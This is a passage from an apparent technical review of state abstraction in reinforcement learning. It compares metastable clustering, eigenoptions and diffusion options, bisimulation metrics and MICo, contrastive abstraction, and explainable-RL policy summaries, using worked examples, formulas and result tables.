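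In a second layout, where one room enclosed another, PCCA+ found no clusters until Mathew lowered the probability of stepping into a doorway to 0.08, so walls alone are not enough to make a set of states metastable. In a third layout, the agent picked up an object automatically when it reached the right cell and could never put it down. Mathew had treated one-way moves as two-way to make the chain symmetric, so the method also proposed a "drop object" option that no policy could carry out.

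Krishnamurthy, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning using Spatio-Temporal Abstractions and Deep Neural Networks*, built a complete learning procedure around the same idea:

1. Train the agent for a while with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward of each action.
2. Freeze its policy, record more episodes and count the transitions.
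3. Run PCCA+ on the estimated transition matrix to get the abstract states.
4. Build an option for each pair of connected abstract states.
5. Continue training with the options available, update the counts and repeat.

The options themselves need no training. Write m_j(x) for the membership of state x in abstract state j. An option from i to j can start in any state that belongs mainly to i, and it favours actions that are likely to increase the membership in j:

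$$\mu(a|x) \propto \max\Big(0,\ \sum_y T(y|x,a)\,m_j(y) - m_j(x)\Big).$$

The probability of stopping is log m_i(x)/log m_j(x), capped at one. It is close to zero deep inside cluster i and reaches one where the two memberships are equal.

In the earlier example of two rooms joined by a doorway, an option from room B to room A moves the agent into the doorway, which raises its membership in A from 0 to 0.7. The option stops there because the doorway already belongs mainly to A.

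A drawback of this shortcut is that memberships vary less within a region the more metastable it is. Far from the door, the best and worst actions therefore have almost the same effect on the memberships, and small errors in the estimated transition probabilities could send the agent the wrong way.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also let rewards affect the clusters. They multiply each observed transition by e^(−ν|r|), where r is its reward and ν is a constant, so that highly rewarded moves look rare. A rewarding goal can then become its own abstract state.

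One test used two rooms of unequal size, with the goal in the second. After three trajectories of 3,000 steps, PCCA+ found three abstract states, one containing only the goal. The method needed two options, compared with 12 for LCut, which searches for bottlenecks in local parts of the transition graph, and 10 for a baseline with random options. Its average return was also consistently higher than theirs. In Taxi, a grid task about picking up and delivering a passenger, the method used 20 options and LCut used 27, but LCut performed marginally better late in training.

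The two-room result does not show how much the division into rooms helped, because one of the two options leads straight to the goal. The researchers also measured training by the number of decisions, counting each option as one decision no matter how many steps it lasted.

For Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine, they trained a network to predict the next frame from recent frames and actions. They then used k-means to group the network's internal states, each a list of 2,048 numbers, into microstates, and ran PCCA+ on the transitions between these microstates. They interpreted one of the resulting options as surfacing for oxygen, and illustrated it with the cluster memberships over one randomly chosen episode. This suggests that the clusters can have a recognisable meaning, but one episode isn't enough to tell how often they do.

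### Distant states as targets

In 2017, Machado, Bellemare and Bowling introduced **eigenoptions**, which use the eigenvectors without clustering the states. For an eigenvector ψ, the option's policy is trained on an artificial reward of ψ(y) − ψ(x) for each move from x to y. Reversing the sign gives a second option. In the two-room chain, the eigenvector for the room is +1 in room A and −1 in room B, so its two options are "go to A" and "go to B", the same as with clusters. In larger rooms, the eigenvector's values keep changing slightly beyond the door, so an eigenoption continues to the far end of the room.

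Bar, Talmon and Meir (2020), in *Option Discovery in the Absence of Rewards with Manifold Analysis*, use diffusion distance to choose targets. They consider a random walk that stays where it is half the time and otherwise moves to a random neighbouring state. Each state x gets the score

$$f_t(x) = \sum_y \big(p_t(y|x) - \pi(y)\big)^2,$$

which is high if the walk's forecast from x is still far from its long-run distribution. Every state that scores higher than its neighbours becomes the target of a **diffusion option**. The agent can start the option anywhere, takes the shortest path to the target and stops there.

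According to a proposition in the paper, the score equals a constant plus the average squared diffusion distance from x to all states, where the distance omits the 1/π weight. This is exact if the average weights each state by π, because the average forecast is then π. Bar and colleagues weight all states equally, so the equality is only approximate when the walk visits some states more than others. On a line of four cells at a lag of one, for example, an end cell's score is 0.208 higher than its neighbour's, but its average squared distance is only 0.188 higher.

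An option between clusters takes the agent to any state in the next region, whereas a diffusion option takes it to one particular state, such as the corner of a room, the end of a corridor or a doorway. So diffusion options also work in a ring-shaped space that has no natural clusters. But in the two-room chain, all four states have the same score by symmetry, so the diffusion method finds no target even though the clusters are obvious.

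Bar and colleagues compared the methods in a maze, a building with four rooms and a ring of positions for a two-jointed robot arm. The table gives the median number of steps to get from one state to another at t = 4. Cover options, another baseline, repeatedly use a single eigenvector to shorten the time a random walk takes to visit every state.

| Environment | States | Diffusion options | Eigenoptions | Cover options | Random walk |
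|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 192 | 217 | 301 | 361 | 565 |
| Maze | 148 | 282 | 446 | 525 | 1,280 |
| Four rooms | 104 | 147 | 160 | 179 | 487 |

Agents with diffusion options also learned to reach new goals faster than agents with eigenoptions, even after the researchers tuned the number of eigenoptions. The advantage was largest in the maze, where the targets lay at the ends of corridors. In the four rooms, the difference between 147 and 160 steps is small compared with the variation between pairs of states.

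The targets may not explain the whole advantage. Diffusion options follow shortest paths on a map that the agent already has, whereas eigenoptions follow their eigenvector, which made some trips in the ring take the longer outer edge. A fairer test of the targets would use the same method to reach them in both cases.

The researchers also tested the four rooms with a wind that blew the agent downwards a third of the time. The high scores moved from the corners to the upper parts of the rooms, which a random walker now seldom reached. The agent still learned faster with diffusion options.

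### The successor representation

An agent can learn the same eigenvectors without storing a transition matrix. The **successor representation** records how often the agent can expect to visit each state in the future, with later visits counting less:

$$M = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t P^t = (I - \gamma P)^{-1}.$$

Here γ is the discount factor and I is the identity matrix. In the two-room chain with γ = 0.99, the discounted visits from any starting state add up to 100, with about 60 in the room where the agent starts and 40 in the other.

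An eigenvector of P with eigenvalue λ is also an eigenvector of M, with eigenvalue 1/(1 − γλ). The eigenvalue of M is 20.2 for the room pattern and 1.7 for the position pattern, so the successor representation emphasises slow patterns, as diffusion distance does at a long lag. But the successor representation sums over all lags instead of using one.

For a symmetric random walk, these are also the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, the matrix from which many methods compute eigenoptions. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of options and related methods, considers this equivalence important because an agent can easily learn the successor representation as it goes. After each move, the agent shifts its estimate for the state it left toward one visit to that state plus γ times the estimate for the state it reached. If the behaviour runs in one direction, M has the same problem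 with complex eigenvalues as P.

*A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions* (2025) describes how this can become a cycle in which the agent explores, learns the successor representation, turns an eigenvector into an option and uses that option to explore further. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) instead starts with the eigenvectors and computes predictions of future features from them, so the agent does not have to learn the predictions separately.

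### Working at several scales

The successor representation also gives the value of a policy, because multiplying M by the expected reward in each state gives the expected future reward. Computing M directly takes on the order of n³ operations for n states. One way to reduce this is to write it as a product:

$$(I - \gamma P)^{-1} = (I + \gamma P)(I + \gamma^2 P^2)(I + \gamma^4 P^4)\cdots$$

Ten factors cover every lag from 0 to 1,023. *A Multiscale Framework for Markov Decision Processes using Diffusion Wavelets* (Maggioni and Mahadevan, 2006) gives a compact way to represent these powers of P. Each diffusion wavelet is a function that covers a neighbourhood of states, and the neighbourhood's size depends on the wavelet's scale. In many cases, the wavelets reduce the computation to about n(log n)² operations. They depend on the policy but not on the reward, so the same wavelets can be used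 for several tasks.

Wavelets can also describe local details that slow eigenvectors miss. In a two-room example with rewards in opposite corners, the values had two sharp peaks. Thirty wavelets reproduced the peaks well, but thirty eigenvectors reduced them to about a quarter of their height.

Bouvrie and Maggioni simplify the decision problem itself. They divide the states into clusters at bottlenecks such as doors, then build a smaller decision problem. Its states are the bottlenecks rather than the clusters, and its actions are policies for getting from one bottleneck to another. They can repeat this on the smaller problem, then solve the problems from coarsest to finest.

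Dividing the work this way can greatly reduce computation. For 1,000 states in 100 clusters of ten, solving each cluster separately takes on the order of 100 × 10³ = 100,000 operations, compared with a billion for solving the whole problem at once, although the coarser problems add some work. The agent can also reuse the solution for one cluster in a different task that contains a similar cluster.

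### From small grids to Atari games

Most early tests used environments with a few hundred states. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) shows that the approach can work from screen images while the agent is learning to play. Its agent, Wayfarer, trains three networks together. One estimates the slow eigenvectors, another learns two options for each eigenvector, and the third chooses between options and single actions to maximise the game score.

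Wayfarer was tested on ten Atari games that are hard to explore or reward an action only much later. It outperformed Rainbow and IQN, two strong agents that also learn from a single stream of play, and matched DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and plays several copies in parallel. In Private Eye, one option learned to reach an important object, which takes about 600 correct single actions. But no agent scored above zero in Pitfall!, and Wayfarer's median score across the games was 69% of the human level.

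After 100 million frames, the median score was 2.5 times as high with the options as without them, and the mean score was 1.2 times as high. Wayfarer is good evidence that slow patterns can help an agent learn, but it does not show that clusters help, because it follows the eigenvectors directly without dividing the states into groups.

Lintunen and Machado also had to deal with slow patterns that the agent cannot influence, such as a countdown timer or passing traffic. An option for changing the timer is useless, so they also train the network that estimates the eigenvectors to predict the agent's actions, which favours features the agent can control. Someone interpreting a recording could similarly mistake a cluster that reflects a timer for part of the agent's strategy.

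### The layout of the building or the habits of the agent

Methods for finding options often start from a random walk. *Useful Spatio-Temporal Abstractions in Reinforcement Learning?* (2012), a Microsoft Research talk on metastable clusters, describes the clusters' boundaries as transitions that are rare under a uniform random walk. *Inter-Agent Relative Representations for Multi-Agent Option Discovery* (2025) notes that researchers also typically use random walks to estimate the eigenvectors for eigenoptions. The resulting clusters describe the layout of the environment and can be very different from the clusters of a trained agent.

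Suppose two rooms of 5 by 5 cells share a wall with one opening in the middle. A walker that steps to a random neighbouring cell stays in a room for 81 steps per visit on average, so the rooms form clusters. A trained agent starts at the far side of room A, walks straight through the opening to a goal at the far side of room B and then returns to the start. It spends only five steps in each room and visits ten of the 50 cells.

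This agent's next position is always certain, and two different cells never lead to the same place at the same time. All ten cells are therefore equally far apart in diffusion distance at every lag, so no grouping is better than another. If the agent sometimes pauses, with the same probability in every cell, the possible future positions from nearby cells overlap, and the clusters become stretches of the route. Even then, the door is no better a place for a boundary than any other point on the route.

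If the agent learned to wait in the middle of a room until a guard had passed, its waiting could also create a metastable cluster that a random walk through the same rooms would not reveal.

Some recordings reflect both the environment's layout and the agent's habits. Krishnamurthy and colleagues let the agent learn a reasonable policy before they count transitions. For Seaquest, they found random play insufficient and recommended exploring with a partly trained network. Wayfarer learns its eigenvectors from experience collected while its policy is changing. This suits learning, since the agent needs skills for the places it can now reach, but it makes the patterns hard to interpret. Comparing a recording of the finished agent with a random walk in the same environment can help separate habits from layout.

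## How do these clusters differ from abstractions based on rewards, values and actions?

Diffusion distance compares states by where the agent goes from them, regardless of the reward it earns. Most of the theory of state abstraction in reinforcement learning instead aims to group states without reducing the reward an agent can earn.

### Five conditions for merging states

In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman classified exact abstractions by what the states in each group must have in common. Most of their conditions involve the value of an action, which is the expected discounted future reward for taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards. Abel states the conditions formally. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman give the guarantees for planning, where the agent knows the transition probabilities and rewards, and for Q-learning, where it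 learns from experience.

| States in a group share | Planning with the groups | Q-learning with the groups |
|---|---|---|
| For every action, the reward and the probability of moving to each group | Finds the best policy | Finds the best policy |
| The value of every action under every policy | Finds the best policy | Finds the best policy |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Finds the best policy | Finds the best policy |
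| The best action and its value | Finds the best policy | Values may never settle, but the highest-valued actions are still the best ones |
| The best action | Can fail | Can fail |

The first condition combines equal rewards with lumpability for every action. A grouping that meets one condition also meets those in the rows below it, so the lower rows allow larger groups.

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the reduction in states with a grid in which each state also has a colour and a counter, each with d possible values. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour, and a good agent never uses it. An abstraction that keeps the value of every action must keep the colour, so the number of groups grows in proportion to d. An abstraction that keeps only the best action and its value can drop both the colour and the counter. One that keeps only the best action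 can also drop the vertical position, but planning with it gives a worse policy.

A smaller example shows how the last condition can fail. An agent chooses between two paths. The left path gives no coins and leads to a box with 10, while the right path gives 1 coin and leads to a box with 2. The best action at either box is to open it, so we may merge the boxes. Both paths then lead to the same group, and the right path looks better by 1 coin however we average the boxes' contents. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the left path is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 coins and the right path is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8.

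The merged states can still represent the best policy, which is to go left and open the box, so Abel's summary table lists a loss of zero for this condition. Cao and Zhou (2024), in *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions*, point out that this result only shows that the policy can be represented. An agent that plans with the merged states may never find it.

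### The cost of merging states with different best actions

Diffusion clusters don't have to meet any of the five conditions. Suppose the two-room building has two buttons. At each step the agent earns 1 if it presses the left button on the left side of a room or the right button on the right side, and 0 otherwise. The buttons don't affect its movement, so the chain is unchanged and the two clusters at a lag of ten are still the rooms.

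An agent that knows its full state earns 1 per step. An agent that knows only which room it is in is equally likely to be on either side, so it earns 0.5 per step on average whichever button it presses. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted reward falls from 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 to 50. Grouping the states by position instead would keep the total at 100.

The best policy has a value of 100 from all four states, so states with equal values are not always safe to merge. The size of the loss depends on how much worse the wrong action is. If the wrong button gave a reward of 0.99, the agent would lose only 0.5 in total. Cao and Zhou propose abstractions that keep these differences between action values and discard the part of the value that is the same for every action, so states with very different values can share a group. However, planning directly with such groups can also fail,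 so their method first estimates the action values from the full state.

The options described in the previous section also avoid this loss, because the agent uses clusters to choose where to go next but still sees its full state when it picks each action.

In practice, states seldom have exactly equal values. Abel shows that grouping states whose optimal action values differ by at most ε leads to a loss of at most 2εR/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward. For R = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 2, and the largest possible return is 10. For γ = 0.99 the bound is 200, twice the largest possible return, so it guarantees nothing.

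### Bisimulation and its metrics

The strictest of the five conditions is also called bisimulation. In *Representation learning via metrics*, Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021) trace the idea from lumpability in 1960s queueing theory, through the study of computer processes, to Markov decision processes in 2003. Two states are bisimilar if the states can be divided into groups, with these two in the same group, so that for every action, all states in a group have the same reward and the same probability of moving to each group.

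The definition is circular, because whether two states belong together depends on how we group the states they lead to. One way to find the largest possible groups is to start with all states in a single group, split any group whose members differ in their rewards or transitions, and repeat until nothing changes.

Exact bisimulation is fragile, since a difference of 0.001 in one reward separates two states. In 2004, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup replaced the yes-or-no condition with a distance:

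$$d(x,z) = \max_a \Big[\, |r(x,a) - r(z,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(T(\cdot|x,a),\, T(\cdot|z,a)\big) \Big].$$

Here r(x,a) is the reward for action a in state x. W_d is the Wasserstein distance between the two forecasts, which is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one forecast into the other. The distance d therefore appears on both sides of the formula. We can compute it by starting with zero for every pair and applying the formula repeatedly. Each application multiplies the remaining error by at most γ.

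Under a bisimulation metric d, bisimilar states are at distance zero, and the optimal values of any two states x and z differ by at most d(x,z), so states that are close have similar optimal values. Diffusion distance does not guarantee that nearby states have similar optimal values.

*MICo* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2021) describes three obstacles to using the metric on large problems, two of which are computation and bias. The number of operations needed to compute the metric for n states grows roughly as n⁵ times the number of actions, so 1,000 states already require about 10¹⁵ operations per action. Estimates from sampled transitions are also generally biased.

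The third obstacle matters most for studying a trained agent. The metric limits differences in optimal value, but the agent's own policy may not be optimal. Two bisimilar states might both have one action that pays 10 and another that pays nothing. If the agent takes the first action in one state and the second in the other, it earns different amounts from states at distance zero. A policy-dependent version solves this problem by replacing the maximum over actions with averages over the agent's choices:

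$$d_\mu(x,z) = |r_\mu(x) - r_\mu(z)| + \gamma\, W_{d_\mu}\big(p(\cdot|x),\, p(\cdot|z)\big).$$

The average reward r_μ(x) is what the agent expects to earn in x, and p is the policy-induced chain, as in diffusion distance.

### Same future, different reward

Suppose an agent always moves from state a or state b to state c, and earns a reward of 1 in a and 0 in b. The distribution over its future states is the same from a and b, so their diffusion distance is zero at every lag of one or more. But a and b are not bisimilar, because their rewards differ. Their bisimulation distance is exactly 1, the difference in reward, because the Wasserstein term is zero.

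This example assumes that the state contains no record of the reward. But many Atari games show the score on the screen. If the state is the whole screen, the point earned in a stays visible, and the futures from a and b no longer match. Bisimulation ignores the displayed score unless it affects later rewards.

### Identical rooms, different places

Conversely, states in different rooms can be bisimilar. Suppose we change the two-room chain so that the agent receives a reward of 1 on the left side of either room and 0 on the right. Then (A, left) and (B, left) are bisimilar under this policy, because both give a reward of 1 and from either state the agent is on the left one step later with probability 0.7.

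The two sides of a room are not bisimilar. They differ by 1 in immediate reward, and their probability distributions over the next position differ by 0.4, so the bisimulation distance d between them satisfies d = 1 + 0.4γd. For γ = 0.99, d = 1/0.604, or about 1.66.

| Pair of states | Diffusion distance at lag ten | Policy-dependent bisimulation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two positions in one room | 0.00025 | 1.66 |
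| Same position in different rooms | 1.33 | 0 |

For the same agent, bisimulation groups the four states by position, because rewards depend only on position, while diffusion distance groups them by room, because the agent seldom changes rooms. If every state gave the same reward, bisimulation would put all four in one group.

### MICo and two independent agents

Castro and colleagues' own distance, MICo (Matching under Independent Couplings), removes the expensive search for the cheapest way to match two forecasts. It draws a next state from each forecast independently:

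$$U(x,z) = |r_\mu(x) - r_\mu(z)| + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[U(x',z')\big].$$

We can read U as the total discounted difference in reward between two copies of the agent that start in x and z and move independently. Computing U takes fewer operations, about n⁴. When rewards depend only on the state, an agent can also learn U from pairs of observed transitions, much as it learns values. The values of two states under the agent's policy differ by at most U.

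One drawback of U is that a state can be far from itself, because two copies that start together soon separate. In the two-room chain with rewards on the left, U is 49.4 between a state and itself and 50.6 between opposite sides of a room. Subtracting the average of the two states' self-distances leaves a reduced distance of 1.19 between the sides. Their values differ by 1.66, so the reduced distance is no longer an upper bound on the difference in value. Castro and colleagues prove with another example that this can happen, but in randomly generated decision processes the reduced distance was larger than the difference in value on average.

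Training deep networks to arrange their internal representations by MICo distance while learning to play improved the overall scores of all five types of agent tested on 60 Atari games. In a network trained this way, the angle between two states' representations already reflects how similar their future rewards are, which would change how we interpret clusters of those representations.

MICo is also mathematically close to diffusion distance. Suppose we replace the difference in reward with a cost of 1 whenever the two copies are in different states. After t steps this has probability 1 − Σ_y p_t(y|x)p_t(y|z). Subtracting the self-distances completes the square, and the reduced distance becomes

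$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \sum_y \big(p_t(y|x) - p_t(y|z)\big)^2.$$

This is half the discounted sum, over all lags, of the squared diffusion distances without the 1/π weight. The two therefore differ mainly in whether they compare futures by the states the agent visits or by the rewards it earns.

| | Diffusion distance | Bisimulation metric | MICo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Ignored | Compared at every step | Compared at every step |
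| Actions | Average over one policy | Largest difference over all actions | Average over one policy |
| Two different future states | Entirely distinct | As different as their own distance | As different as their own distance |
| Time | One chosen lag | Whole discounted future | Whole discounted future |
| Limits differences in | The forecast at that lag | Optimal value | Value under that policy |

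The result for the identical rooms follows from the third row. Diffusion distance treats (A, left) and (B, left) as different destinations, even if the agent would take the same actions and earn the same rewards in both.

### Grouping states that are close in time

Some reward-free methods group states that occur near each other in a recording. *Contrastive Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an agent usually stays in the same abstract state from one step to the next. This assumption is close to the definition of a metastable set.

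Their method first uses contrastive training to give similar vectors to states that are close in time. It then uses a modern Hopfield network, a type of memory that retrieves stored patterns, to form the groups. Starting from one state's vector ξ, it repeatedly replaces ξ with a weighted average of all the stored vectors u_i:

$$\xi \leftarrow \sum_i w_i u_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp(\beta\, u_i \cdot \xi).$$

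The process stops at a fixed point, and all states that reach the same fixed point form one abstract state. If β is zero, every state reaches the overall average, so there is only one abstract state. A larger β gives more abstract states, and a second network can learn to set β for each state. Setting β is similar to choosing the number of clusters in k-means.

In a small environment with two doors, the groups corresponded to being in the first room with the red door closed, being in the first room with it open, and being in the second room. Patil and colleagues also planned routes between abstract states and reached 88% and 92% of goals in two mazes. They reached 86% in an artificial environment designed to have metastable sets, where the agent sees several images from one category before moving to another. These results show that the groups can be used for planning, but the researchers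 did not test planning with groups formed in other ways.

One of their methods chooses actions from the abstract state alone, which assumes that the same action is best in every state of a group. This assumption holds in the image environment. In the building with buttons, choosing actions this way would halve the reward if the groups were rooms.

For a reversible chain, closeness in time is nearly the same as similarity of futures. Diffusion coordinates and contrastive training both reflect how much more often than chance the agent goes from one state to another, though contrastive training usually combines a range of time lags.

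The two ideas give different results when behaviour runs in one direction. In the earlier loop from s through a or b to g and back, a and b have identical futures but are always at least three steps apart in the recording. An agent that walks a fixed route without pausing visits neighbouring cells one step apart. A contrastive method therefore places those neighbours close together, but all the cells on the route are equally far apart in diffusion distance.

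### Allowing some loss

Exact bisimulation often cannot merge any states. A single goal can be enough to separate almost every cell of a maze, because bisimilar states must have equal optimal values and cells at different distances from the goal have different ones. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) measured this in three standard tasks: Four Rooms, Taxi, and DoorKey, where the agent needs a key to open a door.

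| Task | State–action pairs | Share kept by exact bisimulation | Share kept with matched actions | Share kept by the adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 1.0 | 0.952 | 0.318 |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.159 |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 1.0 | 0.201 | 0.133 |

The fourth column allows an action in one state to correspond to a different action in another. This makes it possible to group two mirror-image rooms, where "go left" in one has the effect of "go right" in the other. Plain bisimulation compares actions by name, so it puts such rooms in separate groups.

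Rosas's adaptive method also accepts some error. It uses rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, to balance the information an abstraction keeps against the bisimulation error it introduces. A theorem splits the resulting error in value into two parts:

$$\text{value error} \le \frac{\text{learning error} + \text{abstraction error}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem, and abstraction error measures what the simplification leaves out. The agent starts with a coarse abstraction and moves to a finer one once its learning error falls to the size of the abstraction error, because it would then gain little from more practice at the same level.

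The last column gives the first abstraction at which the agent's policy was optimal. Most of the compression in Four Rooms came from compressing states, while in Taxi most came from compressing actions. The adaptive figures measure how much information was kept, so they are not exact counts of groups. All the tasks were small enough to list every state, and the method has not yet been shown to work on hidden activity like that in the Demon Attack recording.

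### Longer skills need fewer distinctions

A bisimulation can also become coarser if the agent chooses among longer courses of action, called options, instead of single actions. In *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, Huang, Freed and Choset (2026) let two states share a group if the same options are available in both, and if each option has the same expected discounted reward and the same discounted probability of ending in each group. They prove that joining options into longer ones never requires more groups and sometimes allows fewer. For example, a driver may not need to know the current lane when choosing "drive to the shop" instead of the next turn.

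One experiment used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze and limited how much information its abstract state could carry. As the limit tightened, planning with 5-step skills failed first and planning with 20-step skills last. An abstract state of about 56 bits accounted for 98% of the variation in the robot's position with 20-step skills, while one of about 121 bits accounted for only 90% with 5-step skills. At the same number of bits, the abstract states for longer skills kept more information about position and less about joint speeds.

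On six navigation and manipulation tasks, the method had the second-best average rank among seven methods, with an average success rate of 60% compared with 71% for the best. It did well in simple mazes but succeeded only 25% of the time on a task that involved moving a cube.

These abstract states resemble diffusion coordinates at a long lag because position changes slowly and joint speeds change fast. The rewards increase the resemblance. Huang and colleagues train one abstraction for many goals in different parts of the maze. A goal in one of two identical rooms gives the rooms different rewards, so they are no longer bisimilar.

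### Questions about a trained agent

| Question | Suitable abstraction |
|---|---|
| From which states does the agent go on to the same places? | Diffusion distance |
| Which situations tend to occur close together in time? | Contrastive abstraction |
| From which states does the agent earn similar rewards in similar ways? | Policy-dependent bisimulation or MICo |
| Which distinctions could any agent ignore without losing reward? | Bisimulation, or groups with equal optimal action values |
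| In which states is the same action best? | Best-action groups |
| What must an agent know to choose its next long skill? | Temporally abstract bisimulation |

Ordinary bisimulation requires evidence about every available action, but a recording of one agent contains only the actions that agent took and may provide no evidence about the others. The policy-dependent versions of bisimulation need the recorded rewards as well as the states. Diffusion distance and contrastive abstraction need only the sequence of states.

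Groups formed without rewards can also serve several tasks, as Patil and colleagues emphasise, whereas a bisimulation applies to one reward function or a chosen set of them. This advantage is smaller for clusters from a trained policy, because a new task usually changes the policy and therefore the diffusion distances. Clusters meant for reuse should come from varied exploration instead.

Ignoring rewards is an advantage when looking for an agent's habits. Suppose an agent paces back and forth in one corner before every attack, and the pacing doesn't affect its reward. A reward-based abstraction may merge the corner with other places that are equally good for waiting. Diffusion distance can reveal the corner as a separate cluster if the agent stays there long enough. But an engineer who wants to replace the agent's full state with a smaller one needs the reward-based abstraction, because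 diffusion clusters can merge states that require different actions.

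## How do they compare with other ways of summarising an agent's behaviour?

Explainable reinforcement learning is the study of how to make trained agents understandable to people. Several of its methods sort an agent's states into groups and draw them as a graph, with arrows for the moves between groups. The graph looks much like the coarse-grained chain of diffusion clusters, but the criterion for grouping states differs between methods. A method may group states where the network's activity is similar, states where the agent takes the same action, or states that the agent moves between easily.

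### Maps of a network's activity

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) studied deep Q-networks that play the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. They recorded the last hidden layer's activity for 120,000 game states, as in the Demon Attack experiment, and used t-SNE to map the states by how similar that activity was. They contrast their approach with a 2001 method by Engel and Mannor, which placed states according to their transition probabilities, as diffusion distance does.

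They first interpreted the maps by hand, colouring the points by game facts such as the ball's position or the remaining oxygen, and looking at what neighbouring states had in common. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the agent stayed in three clusters until it had dug a tunnel through the left side of the wall, then moved to others where the ball bounced above the bricks. One cluster came from a bug that sometimes let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. In Seaquest, the agent scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. The map showed that it never explored the bottom of the screen and never collected more than two divers.

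Their semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP) automates part of this work. It describes each state by its two map coordinates and its estimated value, then groups the states with a version of k-means that also uses the states recorded just before and after each one. This makes a brief excursion less likely to be assigned to a different cluster. Each move from one cluster to another counts as a skill, much like an option.

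Zahavy and colleagues tried 15 to 25 clusters and several window lengths, and chose among the resulting models by four criteria: how well the model reproduced the network's values, how compact the clusters were, how rarely the agent left them, and how predictable the next cluster was. The third criterion is close to metastability.

The resulting graphs have few arrows, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the Pacman agent spends long periods in well-defined areas. But they also removed arrows with a probability below 0.1 and ignored skills shorter than two steps, which is part of the reason there are so few.

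They also tested whether the model could be used to detect when a game was going badly. They built it from 100 trajectories and estimated its transitions twice, once from the highest-scoring trajectories and once from the lowest-scoring. In 60 further trajectories, they raised an alarm as soon as the agent's moves fitted the low-scoring version better. Trajectories without an alarm scored on average 36% above the overall average in Breakout, 20% above in Seaquest and 4.7% above in Pacman.

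The moves between clusters therefore carry some information about how well the agent is playing. The test does not show how much a person would gain by taking over after an alarm, and a simpler warning, such as a drop in the network's own value estimate, might have worked equally well.

The clusters depend on the choice of coordinates. In a smaller example, an agent in a maze fetches a ball and brings it back, and its two routes overlap. Clusters based on position alone mix the outward and return journeys, so Zahavy and colleagues separated them by mirroring the coordinates once the agent had the ball. Diffusion distance could separate them without this step if the state recorded whether the agent had the ball, because the agent goes to different places from the same cell with the ball than without it.

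### Splitting states on named features

A person has to describe each cluster on a t-SNE map. Another approach forms groups by splitting on features that already have names.

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, do this to build an **abstract policy graph**. Their method needs a deterministic policy, its value function, recorded transitions and a list of yes-or-no features for each state. It first separates the states by the action the agent takes. Within each group c, it then computes the importance of every feature f:

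$$I_f(c) = (q_{f0} - q_{f1})\sqrt{p_{f0}\,p_{f1}}.$$

Here q_{f0} and q_{f1} are the average values of the states without and with the feature, and p_{f0} and p_{f1} are their shares of the group. The method splits on the feature with the largest absolute importance and repeats until none exceeds a threshold. Each final group has an exact description, such as "item 2 and item 3 are present".

Because of the square root, rare features get low importance. If a feature changes the average value by 4 and half the states have it, its importance is 2. If only 1% have it, its importance is 0.4, below the threshold of 1 that Topin and Veloso used in their experiments. A rare situation can therefore be missing from the graph even if it greatly affects the value.

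The method was tested on an artificial manufacturing task in which making one item can use up others. With 15 items, the task has 32,768 states. Graphs built from 10% of the non-terminal states correctly identified the features that mattered in a state more than 93% of the time, and with 80% of the states the figure was 98.7%.

As the task grew from 32 states to more than a billion, the number of groups grew more slowly than the number of items. This is encouraging, but Topin and Veloso generated only tasks that take about two steps per item to solve. Agents with more varied routes may need much larger graphs.

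McCalmone, Le and colleagues (2022), in *CAPS*, add descriptions in words. Their method, Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries, works as follows:

1. A user writes simple statements about the environment, such as "moving right slowly".
2. CAPS records up to 500 time steps, with the state, action and value at each.
3. It scatters artificial points evenly among the recorded ones and trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no splits, to tell the two kinds apart. Branches that contain mostly recorded points become groups.
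4. It chooses how far down to follow the tree by balancing errors in the predicted values, uncertainty about the action in each group, and the number of groups.
5. It labels each group with the statements that are true in a large enough share of its states.

The labels can be so vague that they rule out very little. In Cart Pole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, one label describes the pole as upright and the cart as on the left or in the middle, moving left or right.

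A third method looks for features that distinguish one policy from another. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2022), in *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction*, compare several agents, or the same agent at different stages of training. They divide the state space into boxes by splitting one feature at a time, and choose the division 𝒳 that maximises

$$\mathrm{JSD}(J^{\mathcal X}) - \alpha(m-1).$$

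JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here measures how much one can learn from a single move between boxes about which policy made it. J^𝒳 contains the frequencies of these moves under each policy, m is the number of boxes, and α is a penalty for each extra box. The same criterion then divides the training history into periods.

Suppose an agent in the two-room chain changes sides with probability 0.5 early in training and 0.3 later, but always changes rooms with probability 0.02. Splitting by room gives a divergence of zero, because moves between rooms are equally common in both periods. Splitting by side gives about 0.03 bits. With a small enough penalty, the method would split by side and ignore the rooms, although the rooms are the metastable sets. With only one policy, there is nothing to compare, so the divergence is always zero and the method makes no splits.

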